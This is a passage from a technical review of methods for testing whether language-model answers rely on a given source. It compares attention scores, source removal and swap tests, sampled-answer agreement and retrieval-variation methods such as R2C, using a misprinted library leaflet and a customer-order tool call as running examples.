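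A sink inside the document hides real differences between answers. If useful attention to the document is 0.05 for one answer and 0.10 for another, the logarithms differ by 0.69. If a sink adds 0.30 to both, the values become 0.35 and 0.40, and the logarithms differ by only 0.13.

A more basic limit comes from the order of the computation. The model computes the attention weights at step $t$ before the system picks the token $y_t$, so they are the same for every token it could pick. If two answers both begin "The library opened in" and continue with 1913 and 1931, they have identical source attention at the first token where they differ. At that step, only the probability distinguishes them. High attention there can suggest that the model consulted the leaflet, but not which year it took from it. The attention of the two answers can differ only afterwards, once each has its own year in the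 text. (In the earlier apple example, "red" and "green" would strictly need to share one value for the same reason.)

### Relayed information

Attention can also fail to show dependence that exists, as with "a year before the war" in the library example. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that information from the image may reach later steps through the question's tokens or the model's own earlier output. If a leaflet comes before the question in the prompt, the stored states of the question's tokens may already contain the opening year when the model starts to answer. Cho and colleagues point out that the original image tokens remain available at every step, but the model may not need to attend to them again.

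Relaying can also produce errors. *PAS*, a 2026 paper from the computer-vision conference CVPR, finds that when a model mentions an object that isn't in the picture, it has often ignored the image and inferred the object from what it has already written. After "a table with plates and", for example, "forks" is a good guess whether or not there are any. The paper measures this with the mutual information between the image $v$ and the next object, given the earlier output. In general form, that is

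$$I(v; y_t \mid y_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(y_t\mid v, y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid y_{<t})}\right]$$

The measure of dependence on the image is zero if the image adds nothing to what the earlier text already suggests. Weak dependence correlated strongly with invented objects. The detector, the Prelim Attention Score, takes less compute than this measurement because it uses only the attention paid to the model's earlier output and needs no extra pass.

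High attention to the answer so far can accompany either invented forks or a sound inference such as "a year before the war". Telling them apart requires knowing whether the earlier words were based on the source.

### When a good predictor is enough

One could reply that a score only has to predict good answers. Attention could be a useful sign of a faithful answer even if it doesn't cause the answer to be faithful, just as fever is a useful sign of infection but doesn't cause it.

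This reply is enough for Best-of-N selection, as long as someone has tested the score on similar answers from the same model and only the quality of the chosen answer matters. It isn't enough to show whether the answer would change if the library corrected its leaflet. It also fails if developers train a model to raise the score, because the model might learn to attend to documents more without using them better. Developers could well train models this way, since Cho and colleagues note that researchers already use confidence as a training reward.

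Attention alone is also often a poor predictor of whether an answer is correct. Park and colleagues tested SVAR, the attention score that kept its performance with a blank image, on ViLP, which pairs ordinary pictures with ones that contradict common knowledge. Its AUROC was 50.6% with LLaVA-1.5-7B, close to chance. On MMVet, a set of general questions about images, it was 29.3%, so answers with more attention to the image were more often wrong. However, SVAR was designed for single words that name objects, so it may not be suited to averaging over a whole answer.

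In the same paper, attention was much better at locating things. On images with labelled outlines, regions chosen by attention had a pixel accuracy of 69.3%, against 50.4% for a method that compares internal representations. So attention may be more useful for showing where a model looked than for judging whether its answer is right.

### Removing the source

A source-removal test measures dependence more directly. Let $s$ be the source and $x$ the rest of the prompt. The change in log-probability for an answer $y$ is

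$$\Delta(y) = \log p(y\mid x,s)-\log p(y\mid x)=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p(y_t\mid x,s,y_{<t})}{p(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

A program gives the model the finished answer twice, once with the source in the prompt and once without, and records the probabilities the model assigns to the answer each time. The model doesn't write any new text. The two answers below respond to the library question, with the misprinted leaflet as the source and invented numbers.

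| Answer | Probability with leaflet | Probability without | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1931 | 0.50 | 0.60 | −0.18 |
| 1913 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 3.00 |

The answer 1931 has the highest ordinary confidence, but the leaflet made it slightly less probable and made 1913 twenty times more probable. So 1913 is the answer that depends on the leaflet.

On its own, Δ would be a bad way to choose an answer. If a third answer, 1813, went from 0.0001 to 0.004, its Δ would be 3.69, the highest of the three, although it would still be very improbable. A more sensible score adds the change to the log-probability, with a weight $\beta$:

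$$\log p(y\mid x,s)+\beta\,\Delta(y)$$

With $\beta=1$, 1913 scores 2.08, 1931 scores −0.88 and 1813 scores −1.83.

As in the Old Trafford example, a supported answer gains little if the model already favoured it. Its Δ can't exceed $-\log p(y\mid x)$, so if the leaflet had correctly said 1931, that answer could have gained at most 0.51.

Removing the source handles relayed information better than measuring attention does. In "1913, a year before the war", the phrase "a year before the war" is about as probable without the leaflet, because "1913" is still in the answer. The phrase's Δ is close to zero, but the sum over tokens still includes the large change at "1913". Averaging over tokens would dilute that change. If one token has a Δ of 3.00 and five others have zero, the average is only 0.50.

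Comparing individual answers is also important. Cho and colleagues found that the overall distribution of self-certainty was nearly the same with and without the image, even though the top answer often changed.

### Removing part of the source

Removing a whole document doesn't show which part of it mattered. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) instead remove random subsets of a document's sentences, record the probability of the original answer each time, and fit a linear formula that gives every sentence a weight.

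Testing random subsets of sentences helps when a document repeats itself. Suppose two sentences both give the year, and the log-probability of "1913" is −0.1 with either or both of them and −3.1 with neither. Removing one at a time changes nothing, so neither seems to matter. An ordinary linear fit to all four combinations gives each sentence a weight of 1.5. The drawback is that every subset requires another pass through the model.

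VAUQ, the method by Park and colleagues that competed with LookBack in Best-of-N selection, does something similar for images. It uses attention to find the parts of the image the model looked at most, then blocks attention to those parts and measures how much the model's uncertainty rises:

$$s_{\text{VAUQ}} = H(y\mid v,x)-\alpha\bigl[H(y\mid v_{\text{masked}},x)-H(y\mid v,x)\bigr]$$

$H$ is the entropy of the model's next-token distribution, averaged over the answer. A high score suggests that the answer is wrong. The method blocks 20% to 80% of the image, depending on the model and dataset.

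Park and colleagues compared several ways of masking images on VisualCoT, a dataset that marks the region containing the evidence for each answer. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, AUROC was 75.2% when they masked the whole image, 73.3% for random parts, 77.8% for the most-attended parts, and 78.6% for the marked evidence. Using attention to choose what to mask therefore improved the removal test, but only by 2.6 points over masking the whole image.

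The two parts of the score worked well on different pictures. On ViLP's ordinary pictures, entropy alone had an AUROC of 83.2%, and the change in entropy had 60.9%. On the pictures that contradict common knowledge, the AUROC for entropy fell to 48.4%, and the AUROC for the change in entropy rose to 75.2%. Combining the two gave 83.6% on the ordinary pictures and 70.4% on the others.

A change in entropy can miss a source's effect that a change in log-probability would show. Suppose a picture shows a blue banana. With the picture, the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.95 and "yellow" 0.05, and without it the probabilities are reversed. The entropy is 0.20 in both cases, so it doesn't change, although the picture changed the answer from yellow to blue. The change in log-probability, Δ, is 2.94 for "blue". VAUQ did well on such pictures anyway, perhaps because hiding part of a picture usually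 leaves the model uncertain. The problem could be worse with documents, because a model that has learned 1931 well in training may give it as high a probability without a leaflet as it gives 1913 with one.

### Using removal only in training

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, avoid the extra pass by using removal only during training. Their method, blind-image contrastive ranking (BICR), trains a small network to estimate from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt whether the coming answer will be right. For every training question that the model answers correctly, it adds a penalty of

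$$\max\bigl(0,\ \gamma-(\hat p_{\text{real}}-\hat p_{\text{black}})\bigr)$$

where $\hat p_{\text{real}}$ and $\hat p_{\text{black}}$ are the estimates with the real image and with a black one. The penalty disappears once the first exceeds the second by the margin $\gamma$. After training, the network needs only the real image.

Across five models, BICR had an average AUROC of 78.63%, which fell to 75.31% without the penalty. But a separately tuned network of the same kind, trained only to predict correctness, reached 76.57%, so the penalty probably adds closer to two points than three.

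BICR can't replace LookBack, because it gives one estimate per question before the model has written anything. It also doesn't test whether a particular answer would change without the image. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a difference between the two internal states is necessary but not sufficient for an answer to be grounded in the image. The penalty also applies to correct answers that the model could have given without the image, although there is less reason for the estimate to fall in those cases.

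### Steering the answer

The combined score $\log p+\beta\Delta$ can also guide the model while it writes. *Grounded Decoding* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier method, Context-Aware Decoding, that applies the same formula to each possible next token. The paper's own method leaves out the question instead of the documents, and favours tokens that remain probable given the documents alone. *Dual-Confidence Contrastive Decoding for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Khondaker and colleagues, 2026) compares predictions based on different documents, because simply comparing predictions with and without the retrieved documents treats them all as one source.

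### Replacing the source

Swapping the source for another, as in the test with random pictures, avoids the format change caused by removing it. The results can also differ depending on where the answer came from.

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *The Attribution Blind Spot*, explain why a model's agreement with a document doesn't show that the model used it. If a passage names Paris and the model answers "Paris", the answer could have come from the passage or from memory. If two models always gave the same answers to the same prompts, one by reading and the other by remembering, no analysis of their prompts and answers could tell them apart.

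Yu and colleagues therefore kept only questions to which the model gave a particular answer without any passage. They then showed it either a passage that supported that answer, such as Paris, or a slightly edited version that supported a different answer, such as Rome. If the model was given the edited passage, "Rome" means that it followed the passage and "Paris" that it kept its original answer. The table shows the results for 113 questions with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

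| Passage | Original answer | Edited answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supports the original answer | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Edited | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
| Edited and paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| Edited and shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Supports both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

The model followed the edited passage in almost two thirds of cases, and paraphrasing the passage made little difference. Shuffling it halved the effect, which suggests that the model was responding to more than the presence of the word "Rome". But the shuffled text still changed far more answers than an unrelated passage did.

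Yu and colleagues then tried to predict which answer the model would choose, using the 112 questions on which it clearly chose one of the two.

| Predictor | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Answer margin | 0.992 |
| Size of the change in the model's hidden state | 0.960 |
| ContextCite | 0.868 |
| Change along one learned direction | 0.593 |

The answer margin is the difference between the average log-probabilities of the two answers. It is expected to predict well, since a model usually writes the more probable answer. Its success still shows that once an edited passage has created two rival answers, ordinary probabilities are enough to predict which one the model will give. The second predictor is the distance between the model's internal states with the edited and original passages. Computing it requires both passages but no candidate answers. On another set of 777 questions, the distance had an AUROC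 of 0.978 and the margin had one of 0.999. All these figures measure how well the predictors identify which source a model will follow, not whether its answer is true.

The learned direction was a weak predictor but the best means of control. It is the first principal component of the differences between the paired internal states, the direction along which those differences vary most. Yu and colleagues pushed the model's internal state along this direction without changing the prompt. On 110 questions where Llama had kept its original answer, this made it switch to the passage's answer 24 times. An equally large push based only on the size of the change never caused a switch.

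The comparison is less striking than it sounds, because size alone doesn't indicate which way to push. When Yu and colleagues gave the size-based push the sign from the learned direction, it changed 18 answers. But when the passage and the model's memory agreed, it left accuracy at only 78.4%, compared with 97.8% for the learned direction.

Some of the intervention results also look odd. In the detailed table for Llama, 87.5% of questions improved in each of the 24 comparisons, although the average effect varied more than fortyfold. It would be wise to wait for a replication before relying on those figures. Even without them, it is plausible that a measurement can predict which source a model will use without being part of how the model chooses. The same could be true of source attention.

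### An answer can depend on the source and be wrong

In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) used similar edits to measure how often documents mislead models. They took questions that a model had answered correctly without documents, then changed one statement in a supporting passage so that it favoured a particular wrong answer. The misleading rate is the share of these questions on which the model switched to that wrong answer.

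They tested fifteen systems with two instructions. The strict one was to treat the documents as the main source of truth even if they seemed mistaken, while the soft one let the model use its own knowledge when the two conflicted. Averaged over all systems, the misleading rate was 10.9 to 13.5 percentage points higher under the strict instruction, depending on the dataset. On TriviaQA, models available through an API averaged about 22% under the strict instruction and 10% under the soft one. Agents trained by reinforcement learning to search averaged about 48% and 38%. These groups aren't perfectly comparable, because each system had its own set of questions it could already answer.

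The direction of the effect is unsurprising, because the models were following their instructions. More importantly, how much an answer depends on a document can change even when the question and document stay the same.

In a separate check of 500 questions with two 8-billion-parameter models, the strict instruction raised the share of correct answers replaced by false ones by 14.0 and 9.7 points. It did not clearly increase how often accurate documents corrected the models' wrong answers.

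### Choosing a test

Attention costs the least, but it establishes the least about dependence.

| Test | Extra cost | Access needed | What it can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | Very little | Attention weights | Where the model read |
| Removal with fixed answers | One pass per answer | Probabilities of a given text | Whether the source made an answer more probable |
| ContextCite | One pass per subset of sentences | Probabilities of a given text | Which sentences did so |
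| Swap with fixed answers | One pass per answer and replacement | Probabilities of a given text, plus attention weights if the score uses them | Whether a score follows the source's content |
| Swap with new answers | One new answer per replacement | Text only | Whether the model's answer follows the source's content |

A model can process a finished answer much faster than it can write one, because it can process all the tokens at once. With LLaVA-1.5-7B, VAUQ took 0.73 seconds per question, compared with 0.39 for SVAR and 7.05 for semantic entropy, which has to generate several answers. But many commercial services don't report the probabilities of text that the user supplies, so only the last test in the table is possible with them.

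### A swap test for documents

The random-image experiment in the LookBack paper could be adapted to documents as follows:

1. Collect questions whose answers are in a known document. Have the model write, say, 25 answers to each with that document in the prompt, and check which answers are right.
2. Score the answers with the right document in place. Include average log-probability and self-certainty as well as LookBack's formula.
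3. Replace the document with an unrelated one of the same length, in the same position, and score the same 25 answers again.
4. Measure how much of each score's advantage over a random pick disappears.

If $G_{\text{right}}$, $G_{\text{swap}}$ and $G_{\text{random}}$ are the shares of questions answered correctly with the right document, the replacement and a random pick, then

$$\text{share of gain removed}=\frac{G_{\text{right}}-G_{\text{swap}}}{G_{\text{right}}-G_{\text{random}}}$$

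For example, suppose a random pick is right 60% of the time. If a score raises this to 70% with the right document but only 62% with the wrong one, the wrong document has removed 80% of the score's gain. If average log-probability also lost nearly all of its gain, ordinary confidence would already be sensitive to documents, and there would be less reason to add attention.

An unrelated document is an easy test, though, because it contains no date. A harder test would change only the year in the leaflet, from 1913 to 1931. The pool should include answers written with each version, since otherwise 1931 might not appear among the candidates. A score that depends on the source should rank 1913 higher with the original leaflet and 1931 higher with the altered one.

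LookBack's attention term might contribute little to this harder test. The model would probably attend to the same place in both leaflets, and the attention at the token where the answers first differ is the same for both years anyway. Most of the change in the score would then have to come from the token probabilities. Setting $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ to zero would leave only average log-probability and so show how much the attention adds. The random pictures in the LookBack paper correspond to the easy test, so its result doesn't show whether changing a single detail would change the score.

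## Can agreement among sampled answers test the use of a source?

Customers of a service that returns only text can still ask the same question several times and compare the answers. Self-consistency means choosing the most common answer and taking agreement as a sign that it is right. Agreement is weaker evidence when the model is given the same document each time, because one misprint can make every answer wrong.

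### Ten answers from one leaflet

Suppose a model answers the library question ten times with the misprinted leaflet in the prompt. Nine answers give 1913 and one gives 1931. The vote selects 1913 with 90% agreement, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely the meanings of the answers spread, is only 0.33. Both figures suggest a reliable answer, but the nine answers repeat the same misprint, so together they provide little more evidence for 1913 than the leaflet alone.

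Agreement doesn't show that the model used the leaflet, since the model could also repeat a wrong year it remembered from training. *FaithfulRAG* (2025) separates these cases by also asking each question without the context. It counts an error as overconfidence if the wrong answer is the same both times, and as an incorrect match if the context changed the answer to something wrong that appears in the context. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, 13.6% of the baseline's answers were overconfidence errors and 5.2% were incorrect matches. A different prompt cut overconfidence errors to 8.1% but raised incorrect matches to 7.8%.

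Models also repeat mistakes when they have no document. In Althoubi's tests on GPQA-Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B to the same question matched 77% of the time with reasoning on and 65% with it off. Random picks among the three wrong options would match 33% of the time. The same paper describes work by Tan and colleagues (2025) on questions where all fifteen samples gave the same wrong answer. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.46 on those errors, compared with 0.88 on errors that varied. The low figure is partly due to how entropy is defined, since identical answers have zero entropy and no right answer can have lower entropy.

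If a model's most likely answer is wrong, taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be wrong (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026). For example, if a model gives the right answer 40% of the time and the same wrong answer the other 60%, the majority answer among eleven samples is right only 25% of the time.

Using several models doesn't necessarily help. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A vote among fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, below the best single model's 90.5%, although for 98.4% of questions at least one model was right. In *TriShieldRAG* (2026), Mohanty, Patel and colleagues tested models from three vendors on the same misleading passages. The models reached an agreement of 0.96 on answers that were almost always wrong.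 The researchers concluded that independence comes from separating the passages rather than varying the models.

### How much a vote can gain

*Model Capability Dominates* (2026) gives a formula for the number of independent votes that $N$ correlated samples are worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}}=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)\rho}$$

Here $\rho$ is the average correlation between the errors of two samples. If $\rho$ is 0, the $N$ votes count as $N$ separate votes, and if it is 1, they count as one.

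Suppose a system retrieves one document per question, and the document is right for 80% of questions. In each sample, the model copies the document's answer 90% of the time and otherwise makes a random slip, so a single sample is right 72% of the time. Voting across samples removes nearly all the slips and raises accuracy to about 80%, but more samples can't raise it further because the remaining errors come from the documents. The correlation between samples' errors is 0.64, so ten samples are equivalent to about 1.5 independent votes, and a hundred to hardly more.

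Agreement wouldn't identify the bad documents either if the model copied true and false documents equally readily. It would average 90% whether the document was right or wrong, so its AUROC would be about 0.5. But a model that can answer correctly without the document will sometimes not copy a false one, so agreement is probably still somewhat useful in practice.

### Long prompts

Sampled answers can share an error even when the source is accurate, if the model tends to overlook the same part of it. Byerly and Khashabi (2024), in *Self-Consistency Falls Short! The Adverse Effects of Positional Bias on Long-Context Problems*, tested this with eight models from the GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families. Their seven datasets consisted of summaries and questions about texts averaging 3,600 to 18,400 words.

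Each model wrote eight samples at temperature 1. A majority vote decided the answer on the one multiple-choice dataset, and GPT-4o chose the best response on the others. This improved significantly on greedy decoding in only three of the 56 combinations of model and dataset. In question answering, results got significantly worse in eight of 32 combinations. For summaries, a measure of word overlap with a reference fell significantly in 19 of 24 combinations, but GPT-4o's ratings fell in only five.

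These figures are weaker evidence against voting than they appear, because most of the combinations involved no vote and samples at temperature 1 may be worse than the greedy answer. The multiple-choice dataset is a fairer test of voting, and none of the eight models improved significantly on it.

Byerly and Khashabi also placed one document containing the answer at the beginning, middle or end of a set of 10, 20 or 30. With 30 documents, Qwen-2.5-7B was about 15 points less accurate when the right document was in the middle than when it was at either end. In another task, models had to name the document that contained the answer. When that document was at the end of a set of 30, all eight samples were wrong in nearly 60% of cases.

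They take this as direct evidence of correlated errors, but independent samples could also all be wrong fairly often. If each sample were right 10% of the time, roughly the accuracy they report for one prompt format with the document near the end, all eight would be wrong 43% of the time. Counting how often the wrong samples choose the same document would be more informative. They give one such example, in which seven of eight samples relied on the first document when the answer was in the last.

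Increasing the number of samples from eight to sixteen improved question answering by less than one point, and rearranging the prompt didn't remove the effect of position. One suggested remedy is to make the vote source-aware by weighting each answer by where in the prompt the model attended. A brief search found no repeat of the experiment with models newer than 2024, so the size of the effect today is unclear.

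### Changing what the model reads

In the library example, suppose the ten answers come from five different passages, with two samples for each.

| Passage in the prompt | Answers |
|---|---|
| Misprinted leaflet | 1913, 1913 |
| Website that copied the leaflet | 1913, 1913 |
| Council record | 1931, 1931 |
| Newspaper report of the opening | 1931, 1931 |
| Bus timetable | 1931, no answer |

Support for the original answer, 1913, drops from 90% to 40%. The answer therefore depends on which passage the search happened to return, which more samples from the leaflet alone could not have shown. The vote also switches to 1931, by five to four, but a second website that had copied the leaflet would switch it back without adding independent evidence.

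In symbols, resampling with one document $d$ estimates $P(a\mid q,d)$, the chance of answer $a$ to question $q$ given that document. Changing the search estimates something closer to an average over the documents the system might have found:

$$P(a\mid q)=\sum_d P(d\mid q)\,P(a\mid q,d)$$

*Uncertainty Quantification for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning* (Soudani, Zamani and Hasibi, 2026) applies this idea to systems that search several times before answering. At each step the model writes its reasoning and a search query, reads the results, and decides what to do next. The search engine can return irrelevant documents, and the model can drift away from the question or misread what it found. Each failure can lead to the other, because every search result affects the next query.

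Their method is called Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning Consistency, or R2C. It records one complete run of the system and its answer $r$, then makes $B$ new runs. Each new run starts from a point in the original one and makes one of three changes, chosen at random:

- Query paraphrasing keeps the model's reasoning at a randomly chosen step but rewords the search query.
- Critical rethinking has the model treat what it has found up to a randomly chosen step as unhelpful or misleading, and write a new query on that basis.
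- Answer validation always comes after the last step. The model summarises the retrieved documents, then checks whether they support the answer and whether the answer addresses the question. If the answer fails, the model begins a new line of reasoning.

After the change, the system continues as usual until it reaches an answer $r^b$. The score is the share of new runs that end with the original answer:

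$$c=\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\mathbb{1}(r^b\equiv r)$$

If the original answer is 1913 and seven of ten new runs also give 1913, the score is 0.7. The score measures only agreement with the original answer, so it would be zero if all ten new runs gave 1931.

### Does changing the search help?

Soudani and colleagues tested five search systems, mostly using Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, on 500 questions each from PopQA, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. Each search retrieved three documents from a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Each sampling method used ten extra runs. The table gives the average AUROC, as a percentage, and the average number of different documents retrieved for one score.

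| Method | What the extra runs change | Different documents | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| RrrC | Only the text after the last retrieved document | 5.8 | 70.57 |
| Self-consistency | The whole run, from the start | 15.4 | 74.29 |
| ReaC | Everything after a random step | 16.4 | 76.52 |
| R2C | Everything after a deliberate change | 24.7 | 81.99 |

RrrC is the closest to resampling an answer with fixed documents, and it did worst of the four. R2C had the highest AUROC in 14 of the 15 combinations of system and dataset. Predictive entropy averaged 48.81 and semantic entropy 57.51, so the weakness these scores show with retrieved documents extends to systems that search repeatedly. P(true), which uses the probability the model assigns to its own answer being true, was the best other method at 76.65.

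These results support changing the search, but they don't isolate its effect. R2C also checks the answer explicitly, and for one system, Self-Ask, answer validation alone beat the full mixture. Part of R2C's advantage may therefore come from asking the model to re-examine its evidence. A cleaner experiment would give all four methods the same validation step and vary only the documents.

The score also helped choose between answers from different systems. For each question, Soudani and colleagues added up the R2C scores of the systems that gave the same answer, then picked the answer with the highest total. Averaged over the three datasets, the chosen answer was right 39.9% of the time, compared with 33.0% for the best single system and 37.0% for the best competing way of combining them. Perfect selection would have reached 47.4%. The gain is useful, but it requires 50 extra runs per question,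 ten for each of five systems.

### A picture and a document together

Some questions need two sources. To answer "Where is this bird commonly found?", a model has to identify the bird from a photograph and may need an article to learn where it lives. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) presents LeMUQ, a method for such questions that uses a single answer instead of comparing sampled ones. It records the probability of each token in that answer under four conditions: with both sources, without the image, without the retrieved text, and without either. A small trained network uses these probabilities, along with the question, the retrieved text and the answer, to estimate whether the answer is right.

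Across two models, two datasets and three retrievers, LeMUQ had an average AUROC of 0.880. LARS, a similar trained network that uses only the ordinary probabilities, reached 0.843 after training on the same kind of data. Some of the improvement may come from the retrieved text rather than the source-removal tests, because as the paper defines the two networks, only LeMUQ takes that text as input. When Binz and colleagues left out any one of the four sets of probabilities and retrained the network, the average stayed between 0.873 and 0.879, so no single set was essential.

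A simpler removal test did worse than chance. It replaced the image with a black one and gave low scores to answers whose probabilities barely changed. Its average AUROC was 0.369, which means that answers more sensitive to the image were more often wrong, possibly because a good article can support the right answer without the image. An answer that doesn't depend on one source may still depend on the other, so a score has to consider both.

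LeMUQ needs token probabilities and labelled training data, and it doesn't always transfer between models. A network trained on LLaVA-1.5-7B worked well on Qwen3-VL-4B, but one trained on Qwen3-VL-4B and used on LLaVA-1.5-7B did worse than LARS in all six comparisons. If a model returns only text, a developer could instead vary the article while keeping the photograph fixed, then vary the photograph while keeping the article fixed, and measure agreement each time. Neither experiment tested this.

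### Answering from separate documents

An earlier method, RobustRAG, has the model answer from each passage separately and then combines the answers. One false passage can't affect how the model reads the others, but the model can't connect facts from different passages, and it still answers from irrelevant passages.

As a compromise, *ASTUTE RAG* (Wang, Wan and colleagues, 2024) has the model first write a passage from memory, or none if it has nothing reliable to add. The model then sorts this passage and the retrieved ones into groups whose passages agree, sets aside irrelevant material, proposes one answer per group and compares how reliable the answers are. In one example, the question was who plays David in *Alvin and the Chipmunks*. The model's memory and one retrieved page supported Zachary Levi, and four other pages supported Jason Lee. The model gave Lee, the right answer, 95% confidence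 and Levi 25%.

They tested about 1,000 questions, each with ten passages from Google Search. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Mistral-Large | Mistral-Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 54.5 | 51.3 | 51.1 | 40.2 |
| All documents in one prompt | 55.5 | 53.7 | 54.7 | 48.3 |
| Universal self-consistency | 58.7 | 56.4 | 59.5 | 39.6 |
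| RobustRAG | 56.5 | 45.6 | 53.0 | 46.4 |
| Astute RAG | 61.7 | 59.2 | 59.9 | 51.3 |

Universal self-consistency, in which a model picks the most consistent of several answers, did better than a single answer for the three larger models, even though every sample had the same documents. Errors shared across samples limit how much agreement can help, but random errors are common enough that it still helps. RobustRAG beat the ordinary prompt only with Claude. Its result with Gemini is hard to interpret because the refusal rate was high.

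Astute RAG did best with every model. In its standard form, though, the model reads and groups all the passages in one prompt instead of answering from each separately, so a misleading passage can still influence how it reads the rest.

Wang and colleagues also removed the labels marking which passages came from the model's own memory and which from the search. Accuracy fell from 59.2% to 58.6%, but on TriviaQA it rose from 81.6% to 82.3%. (The text describes these analyses as using Claude, but the figures with labels match the Gemini results.) With Gemini, the full method beat the ordinary prompt by 5.5 points, so most of that gain must come from something other than the labels, such as grouping the passages or adding one from memory.

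The labels could matter more when memory and search disagree. Claude's answers with and without documents conflicted on 19.2% of questions. On those questions, the answer from memory was correct 47.4% of the time and the answer from retrieval 52.6%, but Astute RAG chose correctly about 80% of the time. The ablation doesn't report results for this subset separately.

### When agreement can replace attention

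Agreement among sampled answers can replace attention when the aim is to decide whether to trust a short factual answer and the system can search a varied collection. On GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, R2C had an average AUROC of 83.48, compared with 74.15 for ReaC. P(true) was not included in that comparison because the token probabilities weren't available.

Agreement across varied documents doesn't show that the model used any of them. A model that ignores every passage and always answers 1931 from memory gets the same perfect agreement score as one that carefully reads ten accurate passages. Asking the question again without documents can help separate these cases, although a model that both knows the answer and reads the passages will still look like one that ignores them.

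R2C is also the wrong test when the designated source is one particular document. In a summary of the leaflet, 1913 shouldn't score lower because it conflicts with the council record. A source-swap test with new answers suits that case better. It needs only text, but a program must be able to match the answers, and R2C's tests also covered only short answers.

The amount of computation needed depends on what changes between samples. R2C reached an AUROC of about 77% with three extra runs and about 700 generated tokens. Self-consistency and ReaC needed ten runs and about 1,700 tokens to match it. In the Astute RAG comparison, universal self-consistency used roughly three times as many tokens as the other methods, while Astute RAG added less than 5% to the cost of an ordinary prompt.

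Counts of generated tokens leave out the computation needed to read new documents. If a model gives ten 50-token answers from one 2,000-token document, it writes 500 tokens and needs to process the document only once, provided the system stores and reuses the result. If it answers from ten different documents of that length, it writes the same 500 tokens but has to process 20,000 tokens of documents. The extra runs can happen in parallel, so the user needn't wait ten times as long, but they still cost money.

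## What would a score have to measure when the source is a tool's output?

A tool's output enters the prompt as text, so LookBack's formula could apply to it as it would to a retrieved document. But the model usually requested that output, and may have requested the wrong thing. The model also often has to work out the answer from the output, so the answer may not appear there.

### Three steps with different sources

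Suppose a customer asks for the total cost of order 118. The model calls a program named get_order with the number 118. The program returns a price of 17.50 and a quantity of 3, and the model answers 52.50.

| Step | In the example | What it should rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a tool and its arguments | get_order, 118 | The customer's request and the tool's description |
| Reading the result | Price 17.50, quantity 3 | The returned text |
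| Stating an answer | 52.50 | The two values, and the rule that they must be multiplied |

If the model looks up order 181 by mistake, it can still read the result and multiply correctly, but the total will be for the wrong order. A score based on attention to the returned text would not detect this error. To check the call, the score would have to treat the customer's request and the tool's description as the designated source.

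An agent (a model that can call tools repeatedly) can also find the right value and then not use it. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026) tested agents on 158 multiple-choice questions that required a geochemistry simulator, whose reports can be hundreds of thousands of characters long. Some agents had the output pasted into the prompt, cut to a fixed length, while others had to look it up in a file. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but the agents that used a file gave it as their answer less often.

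### What attention and removal would register

The table compares three possible answers to the customer, with invented numbers. For simplicity, each amount is a single token and the whole answer.

| Answer | Where it comes from | Source attention | Probability with result | Probability without | Δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52.50 | 17.50 × 3 | 0.12 | 0.80 | 0.001 | 6.68 |
| 20.50 | 17.50 + 3 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.001 | 4.61 |
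| 49.99 | A guess at a typical price | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.05 | −1.61 |

Tokens competing at one step always have the same source attention, so LookBack would rank these answers exactly as their probabilities do. The source-removal test separates the guess from the two answers that depend on the result. But 20.50 also has a large Δ, even though the model got it by adding the numbers instead of multiplying them.

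Models often write out their working, as in "3 × 17.50 = 52.50". The model copies the first two numbers from the tool's output, while the total can come from the working. Suppose source attention is 0.20 for "3", 0.30 for "17.50" and 0.02 for the total, and the first two numbers have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. The next table compares the right total with a wrong one, using $\alpha=0.25$ and $\lambda=1.25$.

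| Total | Probability of the total | Average log-probability | LookBack score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52.50 | 0.97 | −0.06 | −0.42 |
| 51.50 | 0.03 | −1.22 | −0.50 |

The total is the number the customer asked for, but it gets only 2% of the weight in LookBack's average, so a very improbable total hardly lowers the score. This is another case of the vanishing weights problem. The right answer still scores higher, but its lead shrinks from 1.16 to 0.07, and a small difference in wording elsewhere could reverse the order.

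The removal test would also have trouble detecting the slip. Once "3 × 17.50" is in the answer, removing the tool's output barely changes the probability of either total. It greatly changes the probability of "3" and "17.50", which are in both answers, so both appear to depend strongly on the output.

A wrong result can score high, as the misprinted leaflet could. If the database lists the price as 71.50 instead of 17.50, the model should calculate 214.50, and it can do so with high confidence, close attention to the result and a large Δ.

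### Confidence in the call

*MICE for CATs* (Subramani, Eisner and colleagues, 2025) estimates whether a model has chosen the right tool and arguments before the system runs the call. In one example, a question about Serena Williams leads to a search for Venus Williams.

A transformer model refines its prediction layer by layer. MICE (model-internal confidence estimators) turns each intermediate layer's state into a rough version of the tool call and measures its similarity to the final call. A small classifier combines these similarities with the probability of the call's tokens. The idea is that a call that takes shape gradually may be more reliable than one that changes sharply in the last few layers.

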